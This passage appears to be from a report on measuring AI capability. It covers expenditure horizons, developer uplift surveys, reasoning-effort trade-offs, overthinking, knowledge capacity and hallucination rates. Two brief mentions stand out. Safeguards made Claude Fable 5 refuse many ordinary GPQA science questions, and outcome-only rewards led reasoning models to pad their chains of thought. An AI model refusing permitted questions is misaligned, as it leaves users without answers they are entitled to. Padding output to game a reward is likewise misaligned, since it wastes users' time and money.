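Six models then worked alone, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, for an expenditure horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of their ideas but described most of the changes as fiddling with knobs.

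Even when an agent is better value than a person for the first $1,000, running it again for another $1,000 does not bring the same gains. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, which leaves nothing for a second run. People start more slowly but can reach apples that the agent can't. In the trial, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings.

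The dollar figures are very uncertain because they depend on the estimated cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could make training 1 percent faster for $1,000, but $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR included computing in the agents' costs, where it made up 70 to 90 percent of the total for most runs, but counted only labour for humans. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, so including it would have added little to the human figure.

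These models were not the newest when METR published the results in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the trial left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, partly because it did well on a budget version of the speedrun. An expenditure horizon exists only if an agent's gains tail off sooner than a person's. Once that stops being true, the two curves never cross, so switching to people doesn't make sense at any budget.

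### Developers who use AI

Most people who use AI at work still do part of the work themselves, and measuring how much time AI saves them has proved difficult. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

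The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to predict the effect of current ones. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work with AI, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI.

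METR expected gains in speed to be larger than gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. That is a large gain in speed, but the display was hardly worth building, and the researcher probably wouldn't have spent a week on it without AI.

Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around when the trial was finding a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the survey is weak evidence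 about how much time AI saves.

Repeating the trial has become harder, partly because developers who must work without AI need more and more extra time as the tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear numerical goal, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI. It does show that a newer model can save its users a lot of time even compared with another recent model.

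### When only part of a project gets faster

Making one part of a project faster has a limited effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a part that takes up a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

A research project might take 100 hours, with 40 spent thinking and 60 spent on experiments, meetings and waiting for deliveries. A model that thinks 50 times as fast would cut the 40 hours to 48 minutes. The project would then take 60.8 hours, making it only about 1.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 48 minutes. To make the whole project ten times as fast, the model would have to speed up about 92 percent of the original work 50-fold.

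The law also helps check reports of large gains. If the threefold speed-up in METR's survey applied to someone's whole job, AI would have to take over tasks that fill at least two thirds of the hours, and more if it needs any time to do them. That is plausible for a programmer who spends most of the day writing code, but much less so for one who spends half of it in meetings.

The calculation assumes that the other 60 hours stay the same, but faster thinking can change how people organise a project. A team might spend ten times as much thought on designing its experiments and then need only half as many. If the experiments in the example took 40 of the 60 hours, halving them would save 20 hours, while speeding up the thinking further would save at most 48 minutes. Faster thinking can also lead to more experiments, because a model that produces ideas quickly may give the team more of them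 to test, as in the NanoGPT trial, where running experiments accounted for most of the agents' costs.

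## Spending more thinking time for better answers

A model that writes many times faster than a person can finish early or use the extra time to keep working on the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the faster a model produces tokens, the more reasoning it can fit into the same amount of time. Greater speed can therefore improve the quality of its answers to some extent.

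### How a reasoning model works

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do very little on a hard question if it has to answer at once. To answer 347 × 86 immediately, it has to produce 29,842 in very few passes through its layers. If it first writes that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, it only has to add the two results. The model uses these written steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, when it produces the next token, much as a person refers back to scratch paper.

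At first, people got models to write such steps by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to write them well. They collect problems whose final answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the token sequences that ended in correct answers more likely. This form of reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write worked solutions by hand.

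OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was failing. With one attempt per problem, it solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12 percent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in 2025. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) notes that R1's training rewarded correct final answers.

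When training rewards only the final answer, a model that finds the answer in 500 tokens and then uses 5,000 more to recheck it gets the same reward as one that stops at 500, unless the developer penalises length. This probably explains some of the padding researchers have since measured.

### Effort settings

Customers can now choose how much a model thinks. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Customers can't turn thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and the default is high. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that at high effort and above, the model usually thinks before answering, even when a user only says hello. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort and above, telling the model to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking.

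A model's effort level affects how long it thinks and how many actions it takes as an agent, but barely changes the length of its visible reply. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises programmers to raise the effort level if the model got something wrong because it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. If the model had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed, Anthropic recommends switching to a more capable model.

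Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 gets most of its capability gain by high effort, and that gains above that level are uneven. On its internal coding tests, xhigh effort raised scores slightly but used many more tokens. The company suggests max effort for measuring the most a model can do, and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter, especially open-ended ones in science and mathematics.

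### How much accuracy the extra tokens buy

OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computation it used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the relation as a formula, which it credits to work by Snell and colleagues in 2024:

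accuracy ≈ *a* × log(tokens) + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the task. Each doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't rise above 100 percent.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at each effort level on an earlier version of its Intelligence Index. At low effort, the model used 13.1 million tokens on the whole set of tests and scored 58. At max, it used 143.7 million and scored 66. That is 11 times as many tokens for eight more points, an average of 2.3 points each time the token count doubled. The last step, from xhigh to max, was poor value because it raised the cost per task by 38 percent, from $2.72 to $3.76, and the score from 65 to 66.

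An eight-point difference on an index that combines many kinds of test can hide large differences on one of them. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests whether models can produce professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, using about eight times as many tokens. Elo ratings predict how often one side beats the other. By the usual formula, the highest setting would win about 91 percent of comparisons with the lowest.

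The gain also depends on the kind of thinking a question requires. *GIM* (2026) tested models at several thinking levels and measured ability in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Among the models that improved most, moving from low to high effort added between 0.62 and 0.92 logits, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly to between 65 and 72 percent. Moving from low to medium effort helped most on spatial and intuitive questions (0.42 logits), followed by procedural and quantitative ones (0.37), and added only 0.17 on questions about constraints. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helped much less when the difficulty was in seeing a picture correctly.

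Other evidence for the logarithmic relation is weaker than it looks. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plotted 19 models' accuracy against the computation per question and found straight-line stretches that flatten out, early for easy mathematics and much later for hard mathematics and science. But each point is a different model running once at full length. A larger model uses more computation per token and may also be better for other reasons, so the plot can't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

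Some models also get more out of each thinking token than others. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 with only 42 million tokens at its highest effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. Developers keep improving this efficiency. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the older Sonnet 4.5 on a set of real programming problems while using 76 percent fewer output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens than before. Token counts are therefore a decent way to compare one model with itself at different settings, but a bad way to judge how much thinking two different models have done.

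### One long chain or many attempts

So far, more thinking has mostly meant serial thinking, in which one instance writes a longer chain of thought. The alternative is parallel sampling, in which many instances attempt the same problem separately and some procedure picks an answer.

Serial thinking suits problems whose steps depend on one another, because each step can use the results of earlier ones, but it takes longer than running attempts in parallel. With enough computers, a hundred parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest one. However, they use about a hundred times as much computation as a single attempt, and none can build on what the others found.

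If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one succeeds in every other case, which is where the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* comes from. For a problem that a model solves only 2 percent of the time, it gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Average number of right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
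| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |
| 149 | 95% | 3 |

An 87 percent chance of at least one right answer in a hundred attempts is of little use unless something can recognise which one is right. About two of the attempts will be right and 98 wrong, so someone who picks one at random still has a 2 percent chance of being right.

The calculation also assumes that *p* is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that a model scores 2 percent on a test because it always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98. It would still score 2 percent after a hundred attempts at each problem. Real models fall between these two cases. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of a group of tasks, always failed another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

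The simplest way to choose among several attempts at a question is to take the most common answer. Doing this with 64 attempts raised o1's score on the AIME from 74 to 83 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent, and it lowered the score on the biology questions from 69.2 to 68.4 percent.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers are scattered. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer wins almost any large vote. But if it gives the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time, that answer wins, and adding votes makes this more certain. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so mistakes can easily differ. GPQA questions have four options, so mistakes are more likely to coincide. This probably explains part of the difference, although o1's mistakes may also have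 been more consistent in biology than in algebra.

A better way of choosing among answers can help much more than a vote. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem with a learned scoring function, o1's score rose to 93 percent.

OpenAI's experiment with the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows how much a model's score can depend on choosing which of its attempts to submit. Like the human contestants, a version of o1 had ten hours and could make 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many candidate programs and used tests and a learned scoring function to choose which ones to submit. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

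The same model therefore scored like an average contestant or a gold medallist, depending on how many answers it could submit. In the last case, the contest's own grading identified the good programs, so 362 points is a fair measure of what the model can do when it can have many programs checked, but a poor comparison with students who had 50 submissions.

A comparison with humans from late 2025 also used parallel sampling. Anthropic gives applicants for engineering jobs a two-hour exam. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, using this method at high effort, outscored everyone who had ever taken it. Because the people worked alone while the model could pool several attempts, the result doesn't show that a single attempt by Opus 4.5 would have come first.

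### How thinking uses up the speed advantage

Long chains of thought can cancel out a model's speed. For work that consists of writing, the arithmetic is:

model's time ÷ person's time = (model's words ÷ person's words) ÷ (model's speed ÷ person's speed)

A model that writes 50 times as fast as a person but needs 100 times as many words takes twice as long (100 ÷ 50 = 2). If it needed only 50 times as many words, it would take the same time as the person.

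Fable 5.2 generates 103 tokens per second. A person typing a 200-word answer at 50 words per minute needs four minutes, in which Fable can write about 24,700 tokens, or 18,500 words. Fable finishes first if its thinking and answer together stay under that total. If the question is hard and the person thinks for an hour before typing, Fable has 64 minutes, enough for almost 400,000 tokens. The model's speed advantage therefore depends heavily on how long the person would have spent thinking.

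Fable 5.2 uses a lot of this allowance. Artificial Analysis found that it generated 275 million tokens to complete the current version of the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. This largely explains why it took more than three times as long per task as the median model, even though it generates tokens at a respectable speed.

Faster hardware lets a model think more in the same time. Fable 5.1 needed 11 times as many tokens at max effort as at low. If a new chip generated tokens 11 times as fast, the model could generate all its max-effort tokens in the time low effort took before, and its score would rise from 58 to 66 with no change to its weights. To a customer who saw only the answers and how long they took, the model would seem smarter. The total time would still grow somewhat, because the tools an agent uses wouldn't speed up.

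Parallel sampling costs more money but adds little time if a computer can check the answers quickly, because a hundred attempts run at once finish about as soon as one does. If a person has to read all hundred, checking them may take far longer than generating them.

### When more thinking stops helping, or hurts

Researchers use "overthinking" to describe a model that keeps writing after it has found the answer, or one whose further reasoning leads it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both problems. On trivial questions, some reasoning models write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for hardly any gain. Several studies from 2025 found that as reasoning gets longer, accuracy first rises and then falls.

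The survey also reports that incorrect answers often come from longer chains than correct ones. This is weak evidence that longer thinking causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long chains and wrong answers. Similarly, the students who take longest over an exam question are often the ones who can't do it. A fairer test varies how long the model thinks about the same problems.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems with token budgets from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 percent of the problems. Accuracy rose with shrinking gains up to 12,000 tokens, then started to fall. The shrinking gains are much better established than the fall, because each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 percentage points and a small decline could easily be chance.

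Another approach is to study how answers change within a single chain of thought. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) looks for the least reasoning a model needs to get a question right, then examines what happens to the answer when the model continues. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six models for an answer at successive points in their chains of thought. Between 41 and 74 percent of the thinking came after measured accuracy peaked, and by the end of the chain accuracy had fallen by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

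The same study found that most of the later steps had no measurable effect on the answer, so they wasted time and money but did no harm to accuracy. Harmful changes became more common relative to helpful ones, but the main shift was towards steps that had no effect. A model with a lot of redundant thinking didn't necessarily lose much accuracy.

The size of the loss may also be overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question stays at 80 percent, and a researcher takes ten answers at each of 20 points along the curve. There is about a 90 percent chance that all ten answers are right at one or more of those points. The curve would then show a peak of 100 percent and, on average, an apparent loss of 20 percentage points by the end. Averaging over many questions before looking for the peak greatly reduces this problem.

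Developers also can't recover the whole loss by stopping the model sooner, because the best stopping point can be identified only afterwards. The study found that both the redundancy and the loss varied substantially between attempts by the same model at the same question. A fixed limit that stops one chain before a late mistake would cut off another before it reached the answer.

A larger thinking budget can fail to help in open-ended work too. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended thinking and 31 to 35 with it. It did best with a budget of 16,000 tokens and slightly worse with 32,000 and 64,000. But the larger budgets didn't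 make it think more, as it used about 5,000 tokens on average with them, compared with 6,000 at the 16,000 budget.

Mathur and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 scored about the same at low, medium and high effort, which they interpret as a plateau. But the three settings used about the same number of tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of more thinking. The test also counts ideas and requires only minimal coherence, so a model could double its score even if no scientist would want to try any of its ideas.

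The strongest recent models show less sign of damage from extra thinking on average, and Fable 5.1's overall score was still rising slightly at max effort. But there are exceptions on individual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally said the model did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days later. Anthropic also lists Fable 5.2's results on two tests of coding and freelance work at levels below max, without saying whether max did worse or wasn't tested.

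On many tasks, more thinking time improves a model's answers by roughly as much as moving to the next model. *GIM* compares the gain from low to high effort with the gap between two frontier models. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels. A customer could get a similar improvement by letting the old model think for longer or by waiting for the new one. But the new model can also think for longer, and it can solve some problems that the old one would fail however much time it had.

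## How much models know compared with any one expert

Extra thinking time does little for questions like what year a small museum opened, because a model either has the date in its weights or doesn't. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared 30 pairs of models with thinking on and off, using 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure facts, probably by making them easier to retrieve, and not at all with the most obscure.

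Breadth is the number of fields in which a system answers questions as well as a specialist. Depth is how much it knows within one field. A family doctor has more breadth than a heart surgeon but less depth. Calibration is how well a system recognises what it doesn't know. A doctor who admits gaps in their knowledge may be safer than a better-read one who never does. Written tests can measure all three, but not tacit skill, such as feeling how hard to pull on a stitch. They can also overstate practical understanding. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models passed tests of a concept and then failed to use it.

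### How weights store facts

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has a "feed-forward" part that works somewhat like a lookup table. Some of its weights respond to a pattern in the text so far, and others then make certain next tokens more likely. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, some weights respond to the combination of "capital" and "Australia", and others make "Canberra" more likely. Li cites experiments in which researchers located and edited the parts of a network responsible for individual facts.

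To measure how many facts fit in a model, researchers use invented ones, so that they know exactly how much information the model has seen. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one such test, which generates biographies of imaginary people by choosing each detail at random. About 213 trillion biographies are possible, so identifying one takes log₂(213 trillion) ≈ 47.6 bits, or about 48 yes-or-no choices. The researchers train a model on many biographies, measure how many bits it can reproduce, and divide by the number of parameters, or weights.

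*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits. At 2 bits, a small model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, enough for 294 million of the imaginary biographies. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

### A rough comparison with human memory

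Nobody can measure a person's memory this way, because nobody controls everything a person has read or heard. But Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, which covers memorising as well as typing, gives an upper limit. Someone who memorised at that rate for 16 hours a day over 50 years, and forgot nothing, would store about 10.5 billion bits. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, could hold 2 trillion bits at 2 bits per parameter, or 190 times as many. Even the 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the person, at 14 billion bits.

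People fall well short of the ceiling, mostly because they don't spend their lives memorising. They also forget, though less than one might expect. AFT (2015), an article from the American Federation of Teachers, reports an average loss of 16 percent across 52 experiments that tested whether people could recognise what they had learned. The loss was about 28 percent on questions such as which years people call the Gilded Age. Both averages combine short and long gaps between learning and testing, and the length of the gap greatly affects how much people forget.

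The comparison is unfair to people because the 10 bits per second leave out most of what they remember about faces, smells and the way home. It also overestimates how much the model stores, since the limit of 2 bits assumes ideal training, in which the model sees each fact many times, and ordinary text mentions most facts rarely. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. The model's weights also have to store grammar and reasoning skills. The comparison also counts all bits equally, whether they record a stranger's birthday or distinguish two diagnoses. The ratio of 190 is decent evidence that a large model can hold more written facts than a person, but it doesn't measure how much more useful knowledge the model has.

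Facts are also harder to compress into a small model than reasoning ability is. Developers keep fitting the same reasoning ability into fewer parameters, and by one measure the ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If facts compressed equally well, accuracy on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li couldn't distinguish from zero. Having ten times as many parameters added about 16 points. A small new model may therefore reason as well as a large old one but know much less.

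In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token. A developer can therefore make a model faster by using fewer weights per token without losing most of its knowledge.

### Knowledge tests and their human baselines

MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Margondai and colleagues note that frontier models now score over 90 percent. However, 6.5 percent of the questions have errors in their official answers, so a small difference between two high scores may depend mostly on which model's answers happened to match the incorrect ones.

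GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, has a much better human baseline. According to Margondai and colleagues, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after excluding mistakes they later recognised themselves. The best model at the time scored 39 percent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent even though they could search the web, only nine points more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

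Claude Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If Fable refused a question, the testers gave it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When they counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell steeply, because Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the science questions.

As models outgrew these tests, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first put each question to leading models and kept only those the models got wrong, which is partly why the first published scores were low. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 2.7 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for o1. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached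 55.5 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Models lose some points because of errors in the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an effort to check and correct the questions, found that flaws in them had biased the reported scores. It cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning.

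*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a purer test of recall, with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models must, for example, give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). They get no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. In November 2025, the best models answered 39 percent correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent correctly, after Artificial Analysis had revised the set and removed questions that had become too easy.

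Fable's 79 percent doesn't show that it knows each topic better than a specialist does. An energy engineer isn't expected to remember the heating value of coke and would look it up. Every answer also has to be short and exact, which leaves out much of what specialists know, such as which published results their colleagues distrust.

### One expert or a panel

One person has almost no chance of scoring well on tests this broad. A physicist who got 65 percent in physics and 34 percent in chemistry and biology would score 44 percent overall on a version of GPQA with equal numbers of questions in each field. If the test covered ten fields instead of three, and the physicist scored 34 percent in all nine outside physics, the overall score would fall to 37 percent, close to the 34 percent expected with no expertise in any field. On AA-Omniscience, someone who knew everything about one topic and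 nothing about the other 41 would score about 2 percent if the topics were equal in size. The average contributor to Humanity's Last Exam wrote only two or three of its questions.

These results follow from how the tests combine fields, so beating one person on them is not much of an achievement. A panel with one specialist for each field is a fairer comparison. In the GPQA example, the panel would score 65 percent however many fields the test covered, and perhaps more if its members could check one another's work. Fable's 93 percent is higher than that too, which is much stronger evidence of breadth than beating the physicist. For Humanity's Last Exam, the obvious panel is the people who wrote it. They would presumably score close to 100 percent, apart from their own errors, but only because they would be answering their own questions.

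A panel of experts is also closer than a single expert to what people use in practice. A hospital that wants to know whether a heart drug is safe for a patient with a rare kidney disease can ask a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist. A model can draw on all three fields at once, which saves the hospital from having to coordinate three people. The hospital would still want to know how often the model gives wrong answers with confidence.

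### Invented facts

Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it answers partly correctly or declines to answer. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and got 79 percent of the questions right, so it must have answered about 12 percent wrongly, which is 57 percent of those it didn't get right. The other rows below come from Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results on the original questions.

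| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

The last column, which leaves out partly correct answers, matters most to someone reading a reply. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it declines most of the questions it can't answer, but well over half of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable declines a smaller share of the questions it can't answer, but its answers are much more trustworthy because it knows more. About one in eight is still wrong, though the questions were chosen to be hard.

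Newer models don't always get better at admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. Large models can have low rates, as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon do at only 4 percent. The third-lowest rate, 8 percent, belongs to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, so the rate alone is a poor measure of knowledge.

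Models guess partly because most tests reward it. Under ordinary marking, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by declining, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Under the net score, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Margondai and colleagues cite research that attributes confident guessing to such rewards in both training and testing.

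Models have the most trouble with rare facts. A model that has seen someone's birthday once may have retained little more than the fact that people have birthdays, so any date seems plausible. Li asked models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. On the most obscure questions in Li's test, the best models scored only 22 to 28 percent, partly by luck. Many of those questions concern computer scientists whose work other researchers have cited only 10 to 50 times, though any colleague in their department would know what they work on.

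A model's weights can't contain anything that happened after its training. A search tool largely fixes this, though the model still has to know enough to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar acronym, which can send a search in the wrong direction. Their test barely measures recent knowledge, since fewer than 2 percent of its questions concern facts that first became available in 2025.

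Models' stated confidence has also been a poor guide to their accuracy. Margondai and colleagues report that the typical gap between the two on Humanity's Last Exam was more than 70 percentage points when the exam appeared. Errors in the exam probably widened this gap, because a model that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the official answer is wrong.

### Dwarkesh Patel's puzzle

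In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, 2025). Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice such connections. In *AI 2027*, a podcast episode from April 2025, he gave the example of someone who noticed that magnesium deficiency had effects in the brain similar to those of a migraine. Magnesium supplements then turned out to help many people with migraines.

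That year, the economist Tyler Cowen joked in reply that models had probably made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025, Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had offered a good answer. Around that time, the AI researcher Abram Demski was also asking for confirmed examples. Demski had heard a rumour that a model had contributed a new idea in chemistry, and thought it plausible but not certain that models could do this. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that experts might not agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

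On Patel's podcast, the writer Scott Alexander answered that people don't notice most connections either. Few English speakers realise that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until someone points it out. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten million facts form about 50 trillion pairs. Having a model write 1,000 tokens about each pair would cost $2 trillion at Fable 5.2's standard price, and nearly all of the output would be worthless. Alexander thought people make discoveries because they have good instincts about which pairs to consider. Patel wasn't satisfied, since some people clearly do notice such connections, and models have far more facts to work with.

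Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested on the same episode that nobody had seriously built software to make models look for connections, and that larger models might do better. Above all, he suggested that nobody had trained models to do this. Predicting the next word of existing text does little to train a model to look for connections that nobody has written down.

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, blamed two differences from human researchers. A model's weights don't change as it works, so it can't build on what it has just thought, and it doesn't think at all between requests. Gwern proposed a background process that picks two stored facts at random and has one model look for a link between them. A second model scores each result, and the system keeps the good ones to use in later combinations. Gwern guessed that this could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run,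 which few customers would pay for an occasional insight. Goedecke, a programmer who tried to build something similar, found that just giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked poorly.

Patel's premise is now out of date. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries and found a sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 recorded vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. Discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated too, even before the Riemann proof.

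These discoveries count against Gwern's first explanation, since models made them without changing their weights. Cowen's joke fits them better. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Earlier models would surely have failed at the same request, so asking was only part of the explanation.

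Kokotajlo's point about training explains more, because developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and both proofs and software flaws are easy to check. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can also time a program or measure how well it compresses a file, and the same review found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of that kind. The review suggests that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or that AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

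Few of these results resemble the magnesium case. Finding a flaw in OpenSSL mostly takes close reading of one program, and a person chose the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to work on. Patel originally asked about noticing a link between distant fields that nobody had thought to ask about, and a rise in the number of solved problems is only indirect evidence that models can do this. Links in medicine also take much longer to confirm than proofs, because a model can suggest a thousand treatments in an afternoon but each one needs a clinical trial.

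## How many copies can run and how well they work together

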